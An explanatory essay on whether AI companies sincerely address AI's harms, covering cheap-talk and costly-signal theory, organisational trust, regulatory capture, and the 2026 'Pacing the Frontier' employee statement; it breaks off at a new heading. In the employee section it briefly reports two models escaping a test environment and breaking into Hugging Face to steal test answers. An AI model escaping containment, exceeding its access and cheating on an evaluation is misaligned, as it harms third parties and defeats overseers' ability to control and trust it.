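# Are Technology Companies Committed to Addressing AI's Harms? Insiders' Concern, Leaders' Motives and Public Distrust

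## The question and how commitment can be judged

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), or run their products on it, say they take its harms seriously. They publish safety rules and pay staff to look for dangerous behaviour in their systems, and some of their leaders warn that the technology could end in catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Fortune, 2026). But only 33% of US adults had confidence in technology leaders in a November survey by the Pew Research Center, according to *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026).

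The dispute is about motives. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists critics' suspicions about the leaders' warnings. Some critics think the warnings are advertising, since a machine able to kill everyone could presumably also do useful work for a business. Others think they are meant to distract from harms already under way, or to bring about regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. Alexander thinks all of these suspicions are false.

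If leaders are sincere about addressing AI's harms, governments can rely more on the rules that companies write for themselves. Otherwise, governments have more reason to inspect companies and compel them to act. Sincerity alone would not settle that choice, because sincere leaders can still misjudge a danger or give way when a competitor pulls ahead.

### Whose motives, and which harms

A company has no single motive. Its executives decide what to build, when to release it and how much to spend on making it safe. Its safety teams' main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from its own AI systems. Other employees, from engineers to salespeople, may care a great deal about harm or hardly think about it, and most have no say in a launch.

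People often use evidence about one of these groups to judge another. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning and said his fears were no "marketing stunt", according to Fortune. His resignation is good evidence that he was worried, but it doesn't reflect well on the executives, since he left because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives. A few alarmed employees also don't represent the rest. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had come to feel that AI was an existential threat, but added that most people at these companies still expect to steer the technology without damage to society.

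The dispute concerns two kinds of company. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general AI models. A platform company, such as Meta or YouTube, runs a social media, search or video service. Platform companies belong in the dispute because they use AI to choose what users see and to answer them through chatbots, and because the public encountered them first. They also have a longer record of promises that outsiders can compare with conduct. The two kinds overlap, because Google owns both YouTube and Google DeepMind, and Meta is also an AI developer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta came fourth when a panel of reviewers graded AI developers on safety that year for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk.

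The harms are also of two kinds. Present harms include chatbots or feeds that hurt children, lost jobs, lost privacy, and systems that treat some groups of people unfairly. Others are catastrophes that researchers fear from more capable systems, such as an AI that escapes human control. Different people study each kind. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) gathered 3,555 papers from AI ethics, a field that has concentrated on injustice and tangible harm, and AI safety, which tries to anticipate risks from what AI systems will be able to do. They had an AI model score how far each paper engaged with the other field's concerns, and classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged.

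That figure describes researchers and doesn't directly measure companies, though companies hire from both fields. An executive who worries about human extinction may care little about what social media shows teenagers, and a platform company may spend heavily on child protection while dismissing catastrophic risk as science fiction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people in one camp can invoke the other's concerns as cover while keeping their own priorities. Any judgment about whether a company "takes AI's harms seriously" therefore needs to specify which harms it means.

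### Four grades of evidence

Outsiders can observe what people at a company say, what they spend, whom they allow to stop a product and what they give up, but not their motives. An indifferent company could produce some of this evidence much more easily than the rest.

Words are the easiest form of commitment to offer. They include ethical principles, pledges, testimony and warnings, and they can cover every harm at once. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House included reporting tests for dangerous capabilities, protecting children and helping workers train for an economy that uses AI. Some of the wording was vague. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", a phrase that doesn't specify how many people the teams would have or what they could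 veto.

What people say can still be some evidence of commitment, depending on when they said it. Alexander points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in 2013, before Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. This is fair evidence that Amodei believes in the danger, but much weaker evidence of what his company will do when caution means losing customers.

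Staff, money, and the computing power that safety researchers need for their experiments are harder to fake, but it is difficult to work out which of these the company would have bought anyway. For example, research that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably may prevent harm, but it also makes the chatbot easier to sell.

Authority means that someone whose job is safety can delay or block a product that executives want to release. A big team without this power can write excellent reports that nobody has to act on. Outsiders can rarely see how much authority a safety team has. A published procedure may name who signs off on a launch, but only an actual disagreement shows who prevails, and companies usually keep their disagreements private.

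A company can also show commitment by giving up revenue, turning away users, or delaying a release while competitors go ahead. These losses count only if the leadership chose them. A company that withdraws a product under a court order, or holds one back because it does not work, shows very little about its motives.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists explain why these grades differ with the theory of cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Cheap talk can sometimes be informative, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, criticise both economists who assume it never works and those who assume it generally does. Whether it works depends on whether the speaker and listener want similar things. In Farrell's example, a market has room for only one firm, and talking beforehand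 helps the possible entrants settle, at least partly, who will enter, because none of them wants to enter alongside another and lose money.

A message tells the listener nothing when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in the lecture *Cheap Talk*. A company that promises safety is often in this position, because it wants customers and regulators to believe the promise whether or not it is true. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, concludes that an AI developer's declared ethical commitment cannot by itself signal ethical intent, because a signal has to go along reliably with the behaviour it stands for.

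A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a company's motives because an uncommitted company would be unlikely to bear its cost. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which examines how an employer can identify productive applicants when it cannot observe productivity at the interview. In the paper's example, weaker applicants are worth 1 to the employer and stronger ones are worth 2. An amount of schooling *y* costs a weaker applicant *y* and a stronger one *y*/2, and it makes neither more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose schooling reaches a certain threshold and 1 to everyone else.

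If the threshold is 1.5, a weaker applicant who studied would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he is offered without studying, so he does not enrol. A stronger applicant would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he does. The employer can then tell them apart, even though the schooling taught them nothing useful. Any threshold between 1 and 2 works. Below 1 everybody studies and above 2 nobody does, so in either case the employer learns nothing. An expensive signal separates the two types only if it costs the stronger applicant less than the weaker one.

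A delayed product costs a committed company less than an indifferent one, even if both lose the same sales, because Spence counts psychic costs along with money. Leaders who care about preventing harm get some satisfaction in return for the lost sales that indifferent leaders do not. This condition fails when an indifferent company has its own reasons to wait, such as a product that was already running late or investors who like a reputation for prudence. Spence also notes that a signal can be informative for one type of job and useless for another. The same should hold for harms: a release postponed over fears of AI-designed weapons is little evidence of the company's attitude to children's privacy.

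An example with invented numbers shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 companies have a leadership committed to reducing harm, so the probability that any one leadership is committed is 0.3 before considering other evidence. If 95% of the committed companies and 90% of the uncommitted ones sign a safety pledge, there are 285 committed signatories and 630 uncommitted ones. The committed share of signatories is 285/915, or 0.31, barely higher than the original 0.3. Now suppose that 50% of committed companies and only 10% of uncommitted ones would accept a costly delay to a product. Then 150 committed and 70 uncommitted companies delay, and the committed share among them is 150/220, or 0.68.

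| Act (invented figures) | Committed companies that do it | Uncommitted companies that do it | Probability of commitment if the company does it | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pledge | 95% | 90% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Costly delay | 50% | 10% | 0.68 | 0.19 |

The last column shows that refusing to sign a pledge that nearly every company signs is more informative than signing it. In this example, refusing counts against a company about as much as never accepting a delay.

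The result depends heavily on the inputs. If delays bring good publicity, so that 40% of uncommitted companies would also accept one, a delay raises the estimate only from 0.3 to 0.35. A more suspicious observer, who starts at 0.05 instead of 0.3, reaches only 0.21 after seeing the original costly delay. Two people can therefore reason correctly about the same delay and still disagree about whether the company's leaders are committed.

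In the example, 50% of the committed companies never accept a delay. Real ones might not either because, according to Rosenstock, an expensive signal may be incompatible with competitive success. A company that stops while others continue can lose its customers and with them its influence on how the technology develops. Executives who are racing may be indifferent to the danger, or they may think that stopping alone would achieve nothing, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

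Some policy analysts use a wider definition, under which a promise can itself be costly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts any statement or action as costly if the sender will lose political standing, reputation or money by backing down. It distinguishes four mechanisms. A company can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, or sink costs at the outset by building testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as those of continuing verification of what it does. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it pays up front and recovers over time, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

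A promise ties a company's hands only if breaking it would hurt the company. According to Axios, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems came near specified danger thresholds. Whatever consequences the four companies expected did not deter them. On that record, a promise to pause is much closer to cheap talk than its wording suggests, unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

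### What trust consists of

Whether the leaders are committed is a separate question from whether the public trusts them. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They trace this willingness to three qualities that the truster perceives in the other party.

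Ability is skill in the particular domain, which for AI leaders includes knowing how to keep their systems under control. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster for reasons other than profit. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable, which includes acting as one says. Someone who openly and consistently pursues profit at all costs would lack integrity in this sense unless the truster approved of that principle.

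Mayer and colleagues say that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, and that a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. The companies and their critics disagree about commitment in the sense of benevolence and integrity. A person who thinks the leaders mean well but cannot control what they are building has good reason not to trust them, even without doubting their motives. Mayer and colleagues also treat a person's general readiness to trust others as a stable trait, so a low rating may partly reflect the person who gives it.

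Mayer and colleagues' model describes two parties inside an organisation who come to know each other, but the public never comes to know a chief executive in this way. The model still suggests that people may judge a distant executive largely on integrity, which Mayer and colleagues expect to matter most early in a relationship, before the truster has had much chance to observe benevolence. If this applies to AI companies, broken promises should be particularly damaging to trust.

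Polls seldom separate these three parts. Pew's phrase about acting "in the public's best interests" mostly concerns benevolence, though a respondent could easily answer with incompetence in mind. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) covers the heads of major AI companies, and respondents could base their answers on any of the three. Someone who thinks these leaders are well-meaning but incompetent can give the same answer as someone who thinks they are competent but dishonest.

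## Three views of the companies' motives

There are three common explanations for why companies warn about AI and keep building it. The sincerity view is that insiders mean what they say and do more to prevent harm than outsiders can see. The self-interest view is that concern about harm is good for business, and companies show as much of it as business requires. The constraint view is that many insiders are sincere, but competition, investors and organisational routine outweigh their concerns.

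More than one of these can be true of the same company, since its executives and its staff may have different motives.

### The case for building what you fear

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he came to run an AI company while worrying about AI. He began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he hoped it would speed up the search for treatments. He says he began to worry later, but he was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. He gives his reasons for building AI anyway partly in this essay and partly in an earlier one.

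1. Advanced AI could do enormous good and enormous damage.
2. The amount of damage depends on how people build and govern it. Amodei rejects the idea that developers are rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.
3. Several organisations can build powerful AI, so a careful group that stays out does not stop the others.
4. A careful group that takes part can test its safeguards, look inside its models and hold back one that seems wrong. If it also makes money, its rivals have a reason to copy it.
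5. Somebody who fears AI can therefore have a good reason to build it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls the hoped-for result a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Amodei thinks refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. If he is right, warning about a technology while selling it is not hypocritical.

The weakest step is the claim about rivals, because a new competitor may make the others more cautious or make them hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing companies have a 10% risk of causing a disaster. A more careful company then joins them, with a one-in-four chance of building the dangerous system first and a 4% risk of disaster if it does. If its rivals carry on as before, the overall risk falls to 8.5% (a quarter of 4% plus three quarters of 10%). If they copy its precautions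 and their own risk falls to 8%, the overall risk is 7%. But if the extra competition pushes their risk above 12%, the overall risk is higher than if the careful company had never joined.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the newcomer's founders are sincere, because sincere founders can still be wrong about how their rivals will react. They are also badly placed to judge whether they should build AI, because deciding to build it brings them influence and a great deal of money, and any founder can believe that their own company is the careful one.

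Defenders can answer that a convenient conclusion may still be true, and that staying out is also risky if the remaining developers are careless. Amodei has since conceded part of the objection about speed. In September 2026 he wrote that work on preventing risks was no longer enough by itself, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that this work can keep up. Sympathetic readers will see this as an honest change of mind, while critics will point out that Anthropic had helped to set the pace of development.

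People who hold the sincerity view also claim that outsiders underrate what insiders do. This is plausible, since customers see the model a company releases and seldom the version it held back, but it is hard to check. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI's risks, but that phrase is too vague to verify. A delay is easier to assess. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a delay to the training of a model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

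### The 2023 statement on extinction

The best-known expression of leaders' fear is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts this risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

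Signing did not oblige anyone to test a model, spend money or slow down, so the executives' signatures are weak evidence of what they believed. They are still some evidence, because not every company's leaders signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's had not. The most likely difference between those who signed and those who didn't is whether they believed in the danger.

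Many of the signatories had no AI product to sell. They included the climate writer Bill McKibben, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor whose work underlies modern AI. Their support makes it hard to believe that companies invented the fear as publicity, but it doesn't explain why the executives signed too.

### Concern as a business asset

According to the self-interest view, looking responsible benefits a company because customers buy more readily, talented people apply for jobs, and legislators see less need for a law. It also costs much less than being responsible, as long as outsiders can't tell the difference. A company that wants only profit will therefore spend plenty on looking responsible, but only as much on being responsible as it needs to keep up the appearance. It can do this without anyone lying, by hiring people who care a great deal about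 harm, publicising their work and ignoring their advice.

Critics call this ethics washing, the use of ethical language, principles or teams to improve a company's image or avoid regulation without changing its conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that ethics was becoming the new "industry self-regulation" because governments that could not or would not regulate technology had come to treat it as the easy option. He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting. DeepMind was at the time involved in a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, for which she blamed the British government.

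Wagner does not think all ethical work is like this, and he proposes six minimum criteria for telling the serious kind apart. A company should:

- involve the people affected, early and regularly;
- accept independent oversight from outside;
- be open about how it reaches its decisions;
- keep a stable list of standards and justify its choice of them;
- never treat ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights;
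- state what happens when its commitments and the law conflict.

Outsiders can check each of these without knowing anybody's motives, which makes the list more useful than an argument about whether the company cares.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but objects to the reaction against it. She argues that critics have begun to equate moral philosophy with ethics boards and self-governance schemes, and to dismiss it along with them. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed activists, scholars and people in the industry, and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics, which is evidence against accusing them all of ethics washing.

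Suspicion of the companies' motives extends to their engineering. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that techniques companies present as protecting the public also have an "ulterior function" of influencing the law. Their examples include encryption and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays with its owners. However, a technique with this second use can still protect people, and the engineers who built it may not have had regulators in mind.

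### Would an indifferent company warn about its own product?

A sharper complaint about the extinction warnings is that they are good for business. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) write in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that such talk can make a technology company's product sound powerful, attract investment and help with recruitment. It can also give executives a leading part in debates about regulation and draw attention away from disputes over copyright and surveillance. Similarly, Quartz wrote that Amodei's long essay of January 2026 on AI's dangers also read as a "positioning statement".

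These benefits are plausible, but they don't establish a motive. To infer one, the critics must also assume that a company with no interest in preventing harm would choose to issue such warnings. Companies in other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products instead of using them to attract customers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was evidence enough. Car makers in the 1960s backed the view that crashes were isolated incidents, which put the blame on reckless drivers.

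Warning about AI's dangers can also hurt a company by bringing in regulators, frightening buyers and giving a future plaintiff proof that the company knew of the risks. Amodei, who as Anthropic's chief executive is not a neutral source, says that speaking up has led people to accuse the company of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

The comparison with aircraft is inexact because a warning that AI may one day threaten humanity gives a business little reason not to buy it. A passenger can avoid an unsafe model of plane by booking a different flight, but the danger from AI is distant and would fall on everyone, whether or not the business subscribed. The business also learns from the warning that the seller expects its product to become extraordinarily capable. An indifferent company might therefore issue warnings, but only about grand dangers from future systems. It would not mention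 the defects in what it sells today or ask for any rule that would cost it money.

The advertising argument is fairly strong against vague talk of catastrophe, but weak against a company that publishes a specific failure in its current model or asks for a law that would delay its own releases. It also does not easily explain Amodei's interest in the danger, which Alexander traces to 2013, when Amodei had no product to promote. Meta went on developing AI although its leaders had not signed the 2023 statement, so a company evidently does not need such warnings to compete.

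Even if every warning about extinction is sincere, it matters whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms. Bristow and colleagues report that people who study bias and inequality fear losing money and regulators' attention to the more dramatic risk, while some who work on extinction deny that there is such an imbalance. *Brainrot* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that safety priorities based on corporate-led initiatives and technical research have left out addiction to AI and the loss of human skills. The Center for AI Safety's press release did call it crucial to address the harms that AI is already causing, but such a statement is easy to write. A better test is how a company divides its staff and money between the two kinds of harm.

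### Regulatory capture

People are also suspicious of what companies want from governments. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes lobbying that leads to a good law and bad laws that the industry did not influence.

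In the classic version of the theory, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules such as licensing because newcomers can't meet them. Critics of AI regulation often have this version in mind. R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, adds sincere campaigners, whom it calls "Baptists". The name comes from an old observation that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, while bootleggers supported them because they profited. On this account, safety advocates persuade lawmakers that a new technology needs controls, and industry lobbyists then alter the controls to suit their clients.

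In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

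The interviewees thought companies influence policy mainly through what policymakers hear and who they hear it from. In fifteen interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, such as companies telling officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, or publishing voluntary rules that become the starting point for legislation. In thirteen, they mentioned direct advocacy. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

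Companies' influence over academic research came up in ten interviews. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives an example: five of the 17 authors on a paper calling for science-based AI policy did not disclose their commercial affiliations.

The experts disagreed about why companies ask for regulation. One believed that some companies put public health and safety first. Another suspected that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to meet the same standard. A third thought companies back rules when a rival's conduct has become unpopular. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If someone could document this for a particular company and bill, it would be strong evidence that the company's public support was insincere.

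In early 2024, most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. Critics have grown more alarmed since. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a "total reversal" in the federal government's stance. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that fear of losing a race has persuaded policymakers in many countries to give up safeguards in the hope of gaining security.

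*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that it harms the national interest. The count depends on what journalists choose to report, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. Instances such as lobbying or a disputed reading of copyright law would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition unless a harmful policy followed.

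The self-interest view can explain anything a company does, a weakness its supporters seldom address. It can explain support for a strict law as an attempt to shut out rivals, and opposition to the same law as a wish for no rules at all. Under this view, warnings can also count as advertising and silence as concealment. Its supporters can fix this by saying in advance what would prove them wrong, such as a company supporting a rule that costs it more than its competitors, or bearing a loss that earns it no publicity. If neither ever happens, the self-interest view is more likely to be right.

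### Sincere people who lose

The constraint view can be true even if no one is cynical. Two companies may each prefer that both slow down, yet each may still hurry because the worst result for it is to be the only one that slows down. Investors who have paid for growth expect it. Managers then reward staff who ship products on time, and safety work that delays a launch starts to look like an obstacle, even to people who approve of it in principle.

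Amodei's own writing supports this account. He accepts that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, counted AI companies among the sources of danger and called AI a "glittering prize" that makes restraint hard.

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them, whether or not the policies help with the work. Under such conflicting demands, when a policy would get in the way, the organisation keeps it on paper and carries on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It can last for years without deliberate deceit, because people assume in good faith that their colleagues follow the policy and nobody inspects very closely. An AI company could satisfy the public with a safety framework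 and its investors with a launch schedule, without ever deciding which takes priority when they conflict.

Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, reviewed accidents in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other fields. They argue that people inside the organisations often knew of the danger beforehand and nobody with authority acted on it, so they reject the common belief that such events are freak accidents. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in low temperatures raised the risk of failure, but pressure at both NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. NASA had grown used to accepting faults that had not yet caused visible harm, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the "normalization of deviance".

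Silicon Valley Bank is a closer match for a company with a well-staffed risk department. An internal stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would damage the bank's bond holdings. The risk staff responded by changing core assumptions in the bank's model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank had the staff, the model and a correct warning, but it lacked a way to change a profitable plan in response to bad news.

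Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to raise a concern does little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. Otherwise managers reopen the argument each time, usually with a deadline approaching. This lesson applies directly to safety teams. Appointing an official critic does not solve the problem either. In experiments on group decisions, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew the dissent was a formality.

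Kroll and colleagues believe that AI companies already show the same symptoms, including safety reviewers who cannot veto a launch and findings about harm that go through the legal and publicity departments. They base this on an analogy, and studies of people who do responsible AI work can test it more directly. They also reject talk of existential risk from hypothetical future AI when it draws attention from present systems, so not everyone who accepts their account of organisations will share their priorities.

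Studies of disasters can't show how often sincere people are overruled, because researchers study the shuttle that exploded but rarely the launches that an engineer's objection delayed. Kroll and colleagues discuss research on organisations that keep a strong safety record for long periods with equipment they know to be unreliable. These organisations investigate small irregularities, let staff cross-check one another's work, and make clear who is accountable for each decision. Leaders can therefore reduce the risk of decoupling, which makes it harder for them to claim that they had no choice.

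The main danger of the constraint view is that "we would slow down if our competitors did" excuses almost any conduct. Leaders also helped to create many of the pressures they complain of when they chose their investors and promised them growth. But the excuse can be tested. If competition prevents caution, a rule that binds every competitor would remove the obstacle, and a sincere leader should want one. An executive who blames competition and also lobbies against such rules gives outsiders good reason to doubt the explanation.

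### Rules that do not depend on sincerity

People who hold the constraint view usually conclude that governments should not rely on anyone's good intentions. A company that already tests its models carefully loses little when the law requires testing, and gains some protection from less careful rivals. The same law restrains a company that would otherwise skip the tests. It still applies if sincere founders retire, sell their shares or change their minds. The case for a good rule is therefore the same whichever account of the leaders' motives is true.

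The main objection is to that proviso, on the grounds that writing rules only moves the problem from the companies' motives to the regulator's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends over time to reflect what concentrated industry groups want, because they have more resources than the public and more at stake. Fast-moving technology makes this worse, since companies know far more about their products than officials do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator partly on these grounds. It notes that a regulator can be captured without corruption, and that other groups AI threatens, from lawyers to media companies, may also put pressure on it.

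The objection is serious, but it applies at least as strongly to self-regulation, where the company is its own regulator. It is better as an argument about how to design rules. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government, funding research independently of industry, requiring more transparency and giving civil society better access to policymaking. Even then, officials will depend on companies for much of what they know, so the companies' candour matters under any system of rules.

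### What each view predicts

The views differ on matters of fact. The table lists the evidence one would expect if each view were the main explanation of a company's conduct.

| Matter of fact | Sincerity view | Self-interest view | Constraint view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff opinion | Worry about harm is common, and executives share it | Executives worry less than they say, whatever their researchers think | Worry is common, along with doubt that the company will act on it |
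| Power of safety teams | They sometimes stop or change a product | They have more influence on publicity than on products | They have authority on paper and lose when a deadline or a rival presses |
| Treatment of objectors | Leaders listen and protect them | The company silences those who could embarrass it | Managers hear them out and carry on, and many leave |
| Costs accepted | Leaders give up money even when nobody is watching | The company pays only where it expects a return | Leaders accept costs that rivals share, and support rules that bind everyone |
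| Candour | Public and private statements agree, apart from real secrets | Leaders sound more concerned in public than in their private lobbying | Insiders admit more worry in private than the company does in public |

Staff opinion is the least useful of these kinds of evidence for judging executives. A company could employ worried researchers under any of the three views, because a cynical company may want them for their reputation and a constrained one may hire them but overrule them. The power of safety teams is better evidence. A team that regularly stops profitable launches would be strong evidence of commitment, but one that never does could be working for indifferent leaders or for sincere ones who feel trapped.

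Observers have to look at what leaders do when competition eases to tell whether they are indifferent to AI's harms or trapped by competition. A company has less reason to rush when it has a comfortable lead, or when a proposed law would slow its competitors equally. If its leaders still refuse to wait, competition was not the main thing stopping them. If they do wait, a delay that outsiders learn of only later, from a court filing or a former employee, is better evidence of concern than one the chief executive announces in an essay.

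## What employees say about AI risks

Outsiders learn about opinion inside AI companies mostly from open letters and from staff who talk to journalists. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. A week later, more than 1,100 people at rival companies signed a joint statement, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

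### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that happens, its signatories write, progress may outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and society may need "the option to buy time". No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the means of slowing everyone together do not yet exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

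The signatories want someone to develop a way to slow AI development, but they are not asking anyone to use it yet. Some headlines suggested otherwise, such as ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some signatories want more than the text requests. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added a personal comment about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI, and likened it to a nuclear reaction that nobody can stop. He wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

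The number of signatures grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,171 soon after, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 at the start of August. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), the first 1,134 signatories had passed an identity check.

Company leaders as well as staff backed the statement. Amodei and his Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan signed it. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards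 and Encode AI, also supported the effort, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

Meta is the exception, because employees who signed there were at odds with the head of their company, whereas those at Anthropic were in agreement with theirs. Huxiu reported that on the day Zhao signed, his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the more dangerous course.

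Signing committed the executives to nothing. Their support fits the constraint view, under which sincere leaders would support common limits. But the signatories asked for tools that might one day make a common limit possible, and an executive could support that and still oppose every actual limit. Huxiu also reported a less charitable reading, in which leading companies that were losing ground hoped to change the rules through regulation.

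Far fewer employees had signed an earlier statement that demanded more. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. By the next month, six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed it, and none of them were corporate leaders, according to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The two statements differ in more than wording, since they came nine months apart and the Hugging Face breach happened in between. Still, "Pacing the Frontier" probably got many of its signatures because it was milder and employers approved of it.

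### How many employees signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked at smaller developers, such as Thinking Machines, or at other large companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

In February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put OpenAI's workforce at fewer than 10,000. On that estimate, more than 3.3% of the company had signed by the end of the first day. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* reports that 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed, which is at least 3.9%. Anthropic's share is higher than OpenAI's unless Anthropic employs over 1.6 times as many people.

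Google's 191 signatories are about 0.1% of the nearly 200,000 people who work for its parent company, Alphabet. That share may understate concern among Google's staff, because most Alphabet employees sell advertising, run data centres or do other work far removed from training AI models. Meta's 62 signatories likewise come from a workforce of tens of thousands.

These percentages are minimums, because some employees who didn't sign may have shared the concern but never seen the statement, disliked its wording or preferred to keep quiet. The signatures show that concern extends well beyond a few dissidents and reaches the top of several research departments, but they don't show what most employees think at any of the companies.

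### What employees tell reporters

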